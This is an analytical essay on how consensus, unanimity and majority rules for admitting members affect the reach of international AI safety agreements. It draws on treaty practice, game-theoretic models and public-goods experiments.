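# How Consensus and Veto Rules on Membership Shape the Reach of International AI Safety Agreements

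## How international bodies admit members

Governments that set up an international body also decide how other states can join later. Some bodies admit any state that signs. In others the members vote on each applicant, and in quite a few a single member can delay an applicant for years. These rules have done a lot to determine which states have joined nuclear treaties, export-control groups and economic organisations.

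The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Researchers and some governments want an international agreement to limit or supervise the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Such an agreement would bind only its members. Suppose the states whose companies build frontier models today sign one, and a few years later a company in another state catches up. If that state stays outside, the agreement covers less of the activity that worried the founders. If the members admit it, it gains a say in how the agreement develops. It may want softer obligations as a condition of joining, or a vote it can use to hold up inspections. Which of these risks the members face depends a good deal on the admission rule, which sets who must agree before a state can join.

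A frontier state is one under whose jurisdiction companies or agencies develop the most capable models. In late 2026 the two that matter most are the United States, where companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models, and China, where companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot build the closest rivals. Magliveras (2026) likens their race to the Cold War contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. The definition does not always point to a single state. Google DeepMind has an American parent but is headquartered in London, so Britain has some legal hold over it. The hard cases for an admission rule begin with the third frontier state. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a handful of governments take part actively and continuously in the main international efforts on AI.

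### Who has to agree

Under open accession, any eligible state may join by its own act and no member can stop it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, works this way. A government joins by depositing an accession document in Washington, London or Moscow.

Consensus means a decision passes if no member formally objects. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), admits states by consensus. India could join in December 2017 because no member objected.

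A stricter rule, unanimity, requires every member to vote in favour unless the text allows abstention. Article 16 of the convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich market economies, requires its Council to be unanimous in inviting a new member, though the Council may unanimously agree to permit abstention in a particular case. According to the OECD's *Members and partners*, the Council also decides whether to open accession discussions, so the members judge an applicant at least twice.

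Consensus and unanimity differ in how they treat silence. Under consensus, a government that dislikes an applicant but wants to avoid a quarrel can let the decision pass by staying silent, whereas under strict unanimity its silence blocks the application. Both rules give every member a veto, the power to stop a decision alone. A veto can also be limited to a few named members, such as the five permanent members of the United Nations (UN) Security Council.

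A qualified majority is a specified share of the votes above half. The UN General Assembly admits a state by two-thirds of the members present and voting, once the Security Council has recommended it. A double majority requires a majority in each of two groups. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can tighten its controls by a two-thirds vote that must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An AI agreement could similarly require a majority of all members and a majority of the frontier states.

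The same vote can admit or exclude an applicant, depending on the rule. Suppose a body has twenty members, three of them frontier states, and fifteen members support an applicant, one opposes it and four abstain. Under open accession, the applicant joins regardless of the vote. A two-thirds rule also admits it, since that requires only fourteen votes, but under consensus or unanimity the one opponent keeps it out. If the opponent abstains instead, the applicant is admitted by consensus because nobody objects, but it is still five votes short of strict unanimity. Under a double majority, which also requires a majority of the frontier states, the applicant fails if two of those three states abstain, even though three-quarters of the members support it.

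### Four kinds of rule

Discussions of membership often conflate four kinds of rules. Eligibility criteria are the conditions a state must meet before members consider admitting it. The admission rule determines who must then agree. The decision rule governs the members' ordinary business, and separate rules govern suspension and expulsion.

The UN Charter has separate rules for which states may join, how they are admitted, how members make other decisions, and how members are suspended or expelled. An applicant must be a peace-loving state that is able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations. The Security Council must recommend it, and the General Assembly must then approve it by a two-thirds vote. The Assembly decides most other questions by simple majority and important ones by two-thirds. It can also suspend or expel a member on the Council's recommendation, though it has never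 expelled one.

Some international bodies are less open than their eligibility criteria make them appear, because meeting the criteria does not guarantee admission. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the export-control group as universal and non-discriminatory for countries that meet its criteria. A state must make or export arms or related dual-use goods, refuse to sell them to countries whose behaviour causes concern, follow non-proliferation norms and run fully effective export controls. Even if a state meets all these criteria, the existing members must still agree by consensus to admit it.

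Davis (2025) argues in *Who Joins the Club* that founders often leave entry conditions vague on purpose, so that members keep their discretion and can favour states that share their security interests. Her example is the world trade regime, where any government that controls its own trade policy is eligible, yet Japan and South Korea got in with help from their Cold War allies and China waited until 2001.

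China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Magliveras, who analyses its founding agreement article by article, finds no eligibility criterion, as Article 10 opens membership to all states. But the Council, the organisation's decision-making organ, must approve each application. Under Article 7, the Council seeks consensus, and if every effort fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend.

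If admissions follow that article, as seems likely, a WAICO of 38 members could admit a state with 18 votes, fewer than half the membership, because 26 members make a valid session. Magliveras points out that the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so the organisation could begin with three members, meet with two and decide on the vote of one if the other abstained.

Admission rules and decision rules can also work against each other. The European Union admits members only by unanimity but makes many of its decisions by qualified majority, so a government that fears being outvoted later has good reason to be strict about admission. Any state may join the NPT, but the parties adopt the final documents of their review conferences by consensus, so each new member gains a veto over the conference's conclusions. In 2022, Russia alone blocked a final document. The problem would be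 greater for an AI agreement whose members also had to set technical limits by consensus and revise them often.

Negotiators have used expulsion less than any other membership rule. In an unusual step, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that now has 46 members, expelled Russia in March 2022, within three weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The NPT has no expulsion clause. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary association not based on a treaty, so it has no formal means of enforcing compliance, according to NTI. Withdrawal, by contrast, is voluntary, and WAICO members may withdraw with at least a year's written notice.

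Davis reports that exit and expulsion are rare even where states come to regret an admission. Admitting a state is therefore close to permanent, while members can reverse a refusal at their next meeting. That alone would favor caution, but delay also has drawbacks, which grow when the technology moves quickly. President Obama announced American support for India's entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement in November 2010, and India joined seven years later. A wait of that length ending in December 2026 would have begun before OpenAI released GPT-3.

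### Reach, capture and dilution

An agreement's reach is the share of frontier AI development that its members account for. Calculating it requires a measure, such as the computing power used in the past year to train all models above a certain size. For example, if hypothetical states A and B account for 60% and 30% of that computing power and sign an agreement, its reach is 90%. If three years later A accounts for 50%, B for 25%, and a newcomer, C, for 20%, reach has dropped to 75% even though neither member left or broke a promise. Admitting C would raise it to 95%. A different measure, such as the number of models close to the best one, could give a different result, so an agreement that refers to reach should specify the measure it uses.

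The number of members is a poor guide to an organisation's reach. Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), and by November there were 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). The first 29 included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). China is the only frontier state in the organisation, so WAICO's reach is roughly China's share of frontier development, and the nine later members can have added very little. The OECD includes the United States but not China, so its reach excludes China's share.

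Capture happens when a member or bloc gains enough votes to steer or block a body against its purpose. Checking for it starts with counting votes. In a body of 38 where everyone votes and decisions need a two-thirds majority, 26 votes pass a measure and 13 stop it. Under consensus, a single objection stops a measure, and nobody can steer the body unless all 38 members acquiesce. Consensus therefore protects strongly against takeover but weakly against paralysis. The votes need recounting after each admission, since one more ally may give a bloc enough votes to block decisions. The check also requires judging whether the bloc really acts together, and whether it is working against the stated purpose or simply disagrees about how to serve it, as a member might when it alone opposes a badly drafted measure.

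Dilution means weakening commitments so that more states can accept them. To detect it, researchers can compare the obligations before and after an enlargement and look for a higher threshold, a new exemption, a later deadline, or an eligibility criterion that members waived for one applicant. Relaxing a limit because a danger turned out smaller than members feared is not dilution, and only the negotiating record can settle why they relaxed it. Founders can also dilute an agreement while drafting it, in the hope of attracting more signatories. Davis makes the broader complaint that bodies often expand too far, and that admitting too many states for strategic reasons makes them less effective.

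Governments also have ways around a blocked admission. A member may drop its objection in return for a concession on another matter, known as a side payment. An outside state may become an adherent, declaring that it will follow the body's rules without getting a vote. When the full body cannot agree, some members may adopt a measure together, which is called plurilateral action. The Wassenaar Arrangement has come close to this on quantum computing. According to NTI, states went ahead with national measures after the members failed to reach consensus.

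### The main bodies compared

Among the bodies in the table, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Australia Group are export-control clubs like Wassenaar. The NSG covers nuclear goods, the MTCR covers missiles, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological materials. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves Antarctica for peaceful use. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that some states outside Europe may also sign. In August 2026 Magliveras found that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it.

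The Wassenaar count comes from NTI, the OECD count from the OECD itself, and the WAICO count from Cao and Sun. The other counts date from 2025.

| Body | Membership | Admission rule |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 191 states, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Open accession |
| IAEA | About 180 states | Board of Governors recommends, General Conference approves, each by simple majority |
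| NSG | 48 states | Consensus |
| MTCR | 35 states | Consensus |
| Australia Group | 42 states and the European Union | Consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | Consensus |
| OECD | 38 states | Unanimity in the Council, which may agree to permit abstention |
| UN | 193 states | Security Council recommends (nine of fifteen votes, no permanent member against), then two-thirds of the General Assembly |
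| Antarctic Treaty | 58 states, 29 of them with a vote | Open accession for UN members; consensus of the voting states to gain a vote |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Fewer than half of the eligible states have signed | Open to Council of Europe members, the European Union and states that helped negotiate it; others need an invitation and the unanimous consent of the parties |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Council approval: consensus, failing which two-thirds of members present and voting |

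## What formal models say about votes on new members

Consensus gets harder to reach as a body grows. Suppose each member independently accepts a given applicant with probability 0.98. In a body of 42 members, the size of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the chance that all of them accept is 0.98^42, or about 43%. With 48 members, the size of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it is about 38%. Under a two-thirds rule, a 42-member body would reject the applicant only if at least 15 members refused. On average fewer than one would refuse, so the applicant would almost always get in.

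The difference persists when members are much less likely to accept. If each of the 42 accepts with probability 0.8, a two-thirds vote still succeeds about 99% of the time, while consensus succeeds less than once in ten thousand votes. For consensus to succeed 90% of the time, each member would have to be 99.75% likely to accept.

Real governments do not decide independently, though, and that can raise or lower the chance of admission. Allies tend to share their likes and dislikes. Davis and Wilf argue in *Joining the Club* that ties like those that helped Japan and South Korea into the world trade regime matter more there than the gains from trade. If the 42 members form six blocs of seven, and each bloc votes as one with a 98% chance of accepting, consensus succeeds 89% of the time. If instead 41 members are certain to accept and the last, which has a border dispute with the applicant,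 has a 16% chance of accepting, the average is still 98%, but the chance of admission drops to 16%. Under consensus, then, the average attitude of the members matters much less than the attitude of the most hostile one.

Objections also persist from one meeting to the next. If an applicant had an independent 43% chance of admission at each annual meeting, it would have an 81% chance of getting in within three years. But a government that objects because of a border dispute will probably object again the next year. It may also drop the objection if somebody offers it enough, and a model has to include bargaining to account for that.

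### Why a powerful state might accept unanimity

Powerful states often agree to unanimity on new members, even though it lets a weak member demand a side payment in return for admitting an applicant they favor. Scholars have mostly explained this choice by legitimacy, since a body that consults everyone looks fairer. Schneider and Urpelainen (2012), in *Accession Rules for International Institutions*, argue that unanimity can also serve powerful states' interests.

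One formal model has a powerful member, one or more weak members, and an applicant that can reform its laws and practices before it joins. Reform is a burden for the applicant but benefits the members. The applicant does not know how firmly the weak members will hold out, so it cannot tell how little reform would get it in. If it values membership enough, it reforms more than it may need to, to reduce the risk of rejection.

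A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can be worthwhile. For each unit of reform, the applicant loses one point and, once it has joined, the powerful member gains one. The body requires two units for eligibility. The weak member dislikes the applicant and will drop its veto only if the powerful member compensates it with one point if it is pliable or six if it is resolute. The powerful member has dealt with the weak one for years and knows how much compensation it requires. The applicant knows only that the weak member has a 40% chance of being resolute. The powerful member provides the compensation whenever admission is worth at least that much to it. If the applicant is not admitted, it cannot recover the points it lost through reform.

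If the powerful member decided alone, the applicant would make the minimum two units of reform and the powerful member would gain two points. Under unanimity, two units are enough only if the weak member is pliable, because a resolute one requires a side payment of six points, more than the powerful member would gain. Six units are always enough. If membership is worth 20 points to the applicant, six units of reform leave it with 14 points for certain, while two units leave it with 10 on average (a 60% chance of 20, less the cost of two), so it chooses six. After the side payment, the powerful member nets five points when the weak member is pliable and nothing when it is resolute, an average of three, compared with two if it had decided alone.

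| Value of membership to the applicant | Reform if the powerful member decides alone | Reform under unanimity | Powerful member's average gain deciding alone | Powerful member's average gain under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | None: it does not apply | 2 | 0 |

The result fails in the other rows. Four extra units of reform raise the applicant's chance of admission by 40 percentage points, so they are worth making only if the applicant values membership at more than ten. If it values membership at eight, it makes the minimum reform and accepts the lower chance of admission. The weak member then either collects its point or blocks the application, and the powerful member is worse off than without the veto. If the applicant values membership at three, even the minimum reform is not worth the risk.

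The result also depends on the applicant not knowing whether the weak member is pliable or resolute. If it knew the member was pliable, it would make two units of reform and the powerful member would net one point. If it knew the member was resolute, it would make six units, but the whole gain would go to the weak member as a side payment. Either way, the powerful member would get less than the two points it could get by deciding alone. It benefits from sharing the decision only when the applicant reforms more than it needed to.

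Something similar happens when a refusal does the applicant little harm. An applicant that can come back next year will offer two units first and add four more only after a veto, which again brings the powerful member's average down to 0.6. Later applicants also learn about a weak member's resolve by seeing whether it held out in earlier negotiations or gave way for little in return.

Schneider and Urpelainen conclude that when their conditions hold, a body does not have to trade legitimacy for effectiveness, because the rule that looks fairer also produces better-prepared members. In their 2009 working paper, they judged this consistent with the growth of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the European Union. But the conditions are demanding, and the example suggests that a powerful state that misjudges them can end up with less than it would have had without the veto.

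### Entrants who will vote on the next entrant

A new member usually gets a vote on later applicants, and far-sighted members will take that into account. *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 2001) models a society that holds a fixed number of elections and then dissolves. The founders and candidates are fixed, and nobody leaves. Each member regards every other person as a friend or an enemy. A period shared with a friend counts as plus one, and a period shared with an enemy counts as slightly worse than minus one. A single vote is enough to admit a candidate, so any member can bring in any friend at any election.

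If there is only one election, members can vote for the people they like, but if there are two, they may do better to wait. Suppose two founders both like Anna, and Anna likes Ben, whom both founders dislike. If they admit Anna at the first election, she brings in Ben at the second. Each founder then gains one for each of the two periods with Anna and loses slightly more than one for the period with Ben, for a total slightly under one. If they wait until the last election to admit Anna, she never gets to vote and each founder's total is exactly one, so they wait. The advantage of waiting grows with the number of people Anna would bring in. If she had two friends like Ben, each founder's total from admitting her early would be slightly below zero.

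A founder can even gain by admitting an enemy. In one example by Barberà and colleagues, a founder has five friends, and the society will hold four elections. Each of the five wants to bring in a friend whom the founder dislikes. Those second-generation friends all want a further candidate, D, who in turn wants E, the founder's enemy. If the founder admits only the five, they bring in their friends at the second election, confident that the newcomers will keep D out until the end for fear that D would bring in E. The founder's total is then about 4. If the founder also admits E at the start, nobody has a reason to keep D out. The five see that their friends would bring in D at once, so they don't admit them until the last election. The founder puts up with E for four periods but ends up with about 11, slightly more than the 10 or so from waiting one period before admitting the five.

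Promises do not easily solve the problem. One founder could let Anna in early if she promised not to vote for Ben. The founder and Anna would both gain, but once she is a member she has no reason to keep her promise. An AI agreement would run the same risk with an applicant that promised to support inspections in later votes.

In this model one vote lets a candidate in, whereas in most of the bodies described so far one vote can keep an applicant out. Under consensus, the founders can veto Ben if Anna tries to bring him in. But Anna, once admitted, can veto Clara, whom the founders want to admit next. Founders who want both women should therefore admit Clara first. By the same reasoning, a consensus-based AI agreement has grounds to admit likely future frontier states early, before governments that would object to them.

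*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015), which first circulated in 1999, considers a club whose members decide by majority vote each period how large it should be in the next. People join in a fixed order of seniority, and those further down the order prefer a larger club. The member in the middle of the order, the median voter, therefore gets their way at each vote, but every change in size also changes who the median voter is. Roberts proves that the club grows or shrinks in one direction until it settles, without ever cycling.

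A club may settle at a size that its median voter dislikes. In an example adapted from Roberts, a club has 13 members and its median voter's ideal size is 12. If it shrinks to 12, the new median voter will cut it to 10, where it will stay. If it grows to 14, the new median voter will raise it to 15. Suppose the original median voter's loss in each period is the square of the club's distance from 12 members, and each future period counts 90% as much as the one before. The total loss is then 10 if the club stays at 13, 36 if it shrinks and 85 if it grows. The club stays at 13 because any change would give control to someone who prefers a different size. The original median voter would shrink it only if each period counted less than a quarter as much as the one before.

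The model covers two kinds of club, which Roberts calls expansionist and contractionist. In an expansionist club, members split the cost of something they all use, so the median voter always wants more members. Roberts suggests the European Union as an example. In a contractionist club, such as a trade union that controls access to well-paid jobs, each member wants the smallest club that still includes them. An AI agreement could be either kind. Members have reason to expand it if they mainly share the costs of inspection and the benefits of restraint. They have reason to keep newcomers out if they mainly share scarce chips or privileged access to models. Offering chips to attract members may therefore make existing members reluctant to admit more.

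### Should an agreement start small?

Founders also have to decide how many states to admit at the start. In 1998 the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued for starting with the most committed states, because a body that starts with everyone has to settle for what the reluctant will accept. A small, committed group can agree on deep obligations (ones that require large changes in behaviour), then admit other states one after another as they become willing to accept the same standard.

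Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, restates the argument with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water and differ in how much they would like to emit. The members set one level for everyone by majority vote. If all eleven join, the level is the one favoured by the sixth most committed state. If only the five most committed join, it is the one favoured by the third most committed, so the smaller agreement is deeper.

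A stricter agreement can, however, reduce emissions less than a looser one with more members. Suppose the eleven states prefer to emit 1, 2, and so on up to 11 units, and the agreed level is a ceiling. With no agreement they emit 66 units in total. If the first five adopt a ceiling of 3, the total falls only to 63, because the six largest polluters are outside. If all eleven accept a ceiling of 6, it falls to 51. This comparison assumes that the largest polluters would sign, which advocates of starting small doubt. It still shows why the designers of an AI agreement need to consider its reach as well as the strictness of its rules. If the sixth state then joins the first five with its preferences unchanged, the median preference rises from 3 to somewhere between 3 and 4. Admitting states in sequence keeps the rules strict only if new members' preferences change before they get a vote, or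 if an ordinary vote cannot alter the founding obligations.

Gilligan objects that the trade-off follows from requiring all members to adopt the same policy, which many treaties do not do. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different greenhouse gas emission levels for different countries. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes an agreement that names the invited states and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the round ends without an agreement and bargaining starts again. Members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old behaviour. Gilligan proves that in this model, adding a member never loosens the limits on existing members other than the proposer.

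In the paper's worked example, four states would each choose to emit 1 unit and a fifth would choose 2, for a total of 6 without a treaty. In a treaty of all five, the proposer gets a limit of about 0.51, the other three willing states get 0.11 each, and the reluctant fifth gets 1.34, for a total of about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, the proposer's limit is 0.47, the other three get 0.33 each, and the fifth still emits 2, for a total of about 3.5. The three accept deeper cuts when the treaty includes the reluctant state because it cuts its own emissions in return.

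Gilligan acknowledges, however, that the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any of its own. It signs only because the model makes the treaty depend on every invited state signing. If the other four could go ahead without it, it would stay out.

Separate limits for each country suit pollution, where a tonne from one country does about as much harm as a tonne from another. But if the main danger from AI is a single model that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon, a generous limit for one reluctant state could undo the restraint of all the others. An agreement might therefore need one ceiling for the most dangerous development, though it could still vary deadlines, reporting duties or contributions to inspection costs. The case for starting small would apply mainly to the ceiling.

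The later paper *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models coalitions over time and finds that one that starts small can grow large if its members cooperate only in part. Agreements in the model tend to be either narrow, deep and long-lived or broad, shallow and short-lived.

### Applicants that can afford to stay out

Most of these models assume that outsiders want to join. Roberts does so explicitly. Barberà and colleagues leave out resignation and do not explain why candidates don't form their own society. Schneider and Urpelainen's argument holds only if the applicant values membership enough. The assumption fits a middle-income country that wants access to a rich market much better than it fits a state that has just reached the AI frontier. Such a state already has the models, would have to accept limits on them if it joined, and could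 join WAICO instead.

Gilligan separates benefits that members can withhold from outsiders, such as lower tariffs, from those they cannot. A country's emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, affect members and outsiders alike. Restraint at the AI frontier would also mostly benefit both. If the United States and China both held back a dangerous line of research, a third frontier state would be safer whether it had joined or not, and its companies would have time to catch up. Members could withhold advanced chips, market access or shared safety research, so the value of joining depends on how badly the state needs those. A state that makes its own chips, or can buy them from a non-member, belongs near the bottom of the table above.

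The club may need the applicant badly. In the earlier hypothetical case, admitting a third frontier state raised an agreement's reach from 75% to 95%. If, in the bargaining example, having the applicant inside is worth eight points to the powerful member on top of any reform, then admission with the minimum two units of reform is worth ten, and the powerful member will pay even a resolute weak member its six points. An applicant that understands this makes only the minimum reform, however much it values membership, because the weak member's resolve no longer affects whether it gets in. The powerful member pays three points on average in side payments and gets no extra reform in return, so unanimity only exposes it to blackmail. The applicant could reasonably ask for a payment too.

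A fixed eligibility criterion could induce some of the reform that uncertainty did. If the founders required six units of reform and could not easily waive the requirement, an applicant that valued membership at 20 would still comply. One that valued it at three would stay out, however, and the founders would lose the state they most wanted. Founders could also provide that the agreement takes effect only once every frontier state has ratified it, which is the feature that keeps the reluctant state in the agreement in Gilligan's model. That would remove the chance to free-ride at the start, but it would let any one of those states block the agreement, and it would not bind a state that reached the frontier later.

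The models of future voting hold up better because they rest mainly on how members behave. Governments that join an AI agreement in its first years, when few of them have any stake in frontier development, will still be members when a new frontier state applies. If admission requires consensus, each of them can object or demand something in return for its consent. If thirty such members each have a 98% chance of accepting and decide independently, the chance that none objects is about 55%.

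## Experiments, simulations and statistics on entry rules

In formal models, members vote on each admission according to what they expect it to bring them. Economists have used the public-goods game to test how people actually vote. Each player divides some tokens between a private account and a common pot. Tokens in the pot are multiplied and shared among the whole group, but a player gets back less than one token for each token put in. Each player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, even though the group earns most if everybody contributes everything. When the experimenter fixes the groups, contributions usually start at a moderate level and fall as players notice that others are free-riding.

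### Groups that vote on newcomers

When players can join any group, free riders follow the contributors. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019), a survey of 62 experimental papers, traces this finding to a 1999 experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, in which nine players at a time could regroup over 30 rounds. Generous groups drew newcomers, and contributions then fell. The generous players paid to leave and start new groups, and the free riders followed them.

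Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation*, tested whether a vote on entry would help. Twelve players formed their own groups over 20 periods under one of three rules. Under free entry, they could move between groups at will. Under restricted entry, they could leave at will but needed majority approval from the group they wanted to join. Under restricted exit, they could join at will but needed their group's approval to leave. Voters saw the player's last five contributions.

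Contributions were highest with restricted entry. Groups favoured applicants who had contributed a lot, and rejected applicants contributed more until a group accepted them. Restricted exit did harm because players who could not leave free riders retaliated by cutting their own contributions. But the entry vote also kept groups small, and in this game larger groups were worth more to every member, so players with restricted entry earned less on average than players under either of the other rules.

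*Coming and going* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2009), a follow-up, changed the game so that crowding reduced what each member received. Restricted entry now raised total earnings as well as contributions, and contributors no longer earned less than free riders. An AI agreement whose members mainly benefit from one another's restraint is closer to the 2008 game, in which the vote raised members' contributions but lowered their earnings. An agreement that attracts members mainly by offering a limited supply of chips is closer to the 2009 game.

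Charness and Yang (2014), in *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups*, gave players more ways to reshape their groups. Their working paper, *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision* (2008), has the details. They put nine students at a time into three groups of three. After every three periods, the students learned what each member of their own group had contributed and the other groups' average contributions. Anyone could then leave, a majority could expel a member, and two groups could merge if at least 60% of the members of each agreed. Each block of 15 periods had four such rounds of voting, and the students received new identification numbers for the second block.

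In one version, a token in the pot produced more in a larger group, with a return of 1.455 tokens in a group of three and 2.577 in a group of nine. In another, the return rose to 1.6 tokens in a group of four and stayed there in larger groups. A further 54 students played in fixed groups.

| Version | Students | Share of tokens contributed | Votes after which a group had six or more of the nine students |
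|---|---|---|---|
| Return rises up to nine members | 63 | 91% | 46 of 56 |
| Return stops rising at four members | 54 | 84% | 7 of 48 |
| Fixed groups of three, six or nine | 54 | Fell to 20–30% by the end | No votes |

The contribution figures for the first two versions leave out the last three periods of each block, which came after the final vote. Contributions collapsed in those periods.

Groups here grew large when growth benefited their members, whereas voters in the 2008 experiment by Ahn and colleagues kept groups small even when growth would have benefited them. One likely reason is that members here could expel newcomers who disappointed them, which made admission less risky. Expulsion was also reversible, and 39 of the 117 students who could regroup began as poor contributors and ended as good ones. International bodies seldom expel anyone, so their members vote on applicants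 without that protection.

Students contributed while a later vote could still exclude them, and contributions collapsed after the final vote. The same could happen in treaties, because a state that has just joined a body with no expulsion clause is in much the same position as a student in the last three periods.

In some experiments, players enter a group by giving up money instead of winning a vote, much as states meet a demanding eligibility criterion under open accession. Guido and colleagues describe an experiment by Brekke and colleagues in which players chose between a group that paid its members a bonus and a group that sent the same bonus to the Red Cross. Players who had contributed more in an earlier game chose the charitable group, and contributions there stayed high while they declined in the other one. When the experimenters withheld the bonus from one group without donating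 it, hardly anybody chose that group. In an experiment by Aimone and colleagues that involved no charity, players could show they were willing to cooperate by giving up part of the return on their private account, and those who gave up more also contributed more. A demanding criterion can evidently do some of the screening that a vote does, although its design matters.

### What unanimity does to larger groups

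Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, asked 308 students to form binding agreements in groups of four, eight or twelve. In each of 20 rounds, every player received ten points and said whether they were willing to commit all ten to a common pot. The willing players then voted on the agreement, which took effect only if their vote was unanimous. Players who had not volunteered could keep their points and still received their share of the pot.

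Groups of four students formed an agreement in 39% of rounds, groups of eight in 15% and groups of twelve in 11%. The students were voting on whether to launch a body, so the result applies most directly to an AI treaty that takes effect only when every invited state has ratified it.

The payoffs explain the failures. In a group of four, each player ends up with 10 points if nobody commits and 23 if everybody does. If three commit and one stays out, the three get 17 each and the outsider gets 28. The three do better than with no agreement, yet about a fifth of the players always voted against coalitions that included at least three-quarters of the group but not all of it. The same players almost always voted yes when everybody had volunteered, so they were objecting to binding themselves while somebody else profited.

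The proportion of voters who objected hardly varied with group size, but one objector can block a proposal under unanimity. Larger groups were more likely to contain one, as the arithmetic of consensus in the previous section implies. There was at least one objector in 42% of groups of four, 77% of groups of eight and 90% of groups of twelve. Coalitions that included most but not all of the group won approval 44% of the time in groups of four and 11% to 13% of the time in the larger groups.

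After a failed vote, most holdouts still did not volunteer. In groups of four, a player who had stayed out volunteered in the next round 45% of the time, compared with 28% in the larger groups. Gilligan's model relies on holdouts changing course, because it assumes that a reluctant state signs when the treaty would otherwise fail.

### What students can show about states

A rule's effect is easier to identify in a laboratory experiment than in the historical record, because the experimenter decides which rule each group gets. If groups under one rule contribute more, the rule is the likely cause.

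But the players are much more alike than states are. Each has the same endowment and one vote, and a group that loses a contributor can recruit another, whereas an AI agreement that lost the United States could not replace it. Students playing for about $20 don't have to justify their choices to anyone. A government might accept an unequal bargain that a student would reject, because more is at stake, or it might refuse one more readily than a student would, because an election is coming.

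Accurate information matters even more. The voters in the experiments by Ahn and colleagues knew exactly what an applicant had contributed, whereas governments may not know how large a model another state's companies are training. Guido and colleagues report an experiment by Nicklisch and colleagues in which most players chose a group whose members could punish one another when they saw others' contributions accurately, but chose a group without punishment when the information was right only half the time. States may likewise be unwilling to join a body that can penalise them until they trust its inspections.

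Guido and colleagues also pooled the experiments statistically and found no significant difference in contributions between studies that let players sort themselves and studies in which the experimenter sorted them. Contributors were no more likely to end up with other contributors when they chose for themselves. The pool covers many kinds of sorting, so it provides little evidence about entry votes in particular, but it counts against the idea that a freely chosen club will automatically be committed.

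### Twelve regions and a climate treaty

Simulations can give players the size and interests of actual countries. The fullest comparison of admission rules is *The effect of membership rules and voting schemes* (Finus, Altamirano-Cabrera and Van Ierland, 2005), which divides the world into twelve regions and uses a climate model to estimate what each would gain from lower emissions and what it would pay to cut its own. It concludes that restricted membership works better than open accession, and admission by unanimity better than admission by majority. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) gives figures from the same model.

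An agreement is stable in this model if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. If members can vote on admission, the agreement can also be stable when an outsider would gain by joining, as long as the members refuse to admit it. Members cut emissions by the amount that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

| Arrangement | Best stable agreement | Emission cuts, 2010–2110 | Global welfare, billion dollars | Share of the possible gain |
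|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open accession | None | 4.6% | 1,960 | 0% |
| Admission by majority | Former Soviet Union, Brazil, rest of the world | 5.0% | 2,131 | 4% |
| Admission by unanimity | Energy exporters, China | 5.2% | 2,190 | 6% |
| Unanimity, several agreements at once | Three small agreements covering seven regions | 5.8% | 2,452 | 12% |
| Open accession, members share the gains in proportion to emissions | United States, Eastern Europe, energy exporters, China | 8.6% | 3,418 | 36% |
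| Full cooperation | Not stable | 21.4% | 6,031 | 100% |

The ranking agrees with the conclusion of Finus and colleagues, but the differences between admission rules are small. Moving from open accession to unanimity captures 6% of the possible gain. Sharing the gains in proportion to members' emissions can capture six times as much, without any vote on admission. Formulas that sound fairer do worse. Sharing by population achieves no more than unanimity, because it offers too little to the regions whose participation matters most.

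An example with invented numbers shows why a vote helps. Regions A and B each gain one point from every unit of emissions cut anywhere, and region E gains four. A cut costs A or B half the square of the amount it cuts, and the same cut costs E ten times as much. If A and B make an agreement, each cuts two units and ends up with 2.4 points, compared with 1.9 without it. E benefits from their cuts without joining and ends up with 16.8 points.

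E would still like to join, because the members would then have to take its interests into account. A and B would each cut six units. E would rise to 48.6 points, while A and B would drop to 5.4 below zero, so they would leave and the agreement would collapse. If A and B can vote on E's application, they reject it and keep their modest agreement. Unanimity protects agreements better in the model because, under majority rule, a majority can still admit an entrant that makes the other members worse off, and those members then leave.

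Refusing E is a poor outcome for the world, though. If E paid A and B 12 points each, each would have 6.6 points, more than the 6 either would get by leaving while the other two carried on. E would still have 24.6. All three would do better if E were admitted and made this side payment than if E were excluded.

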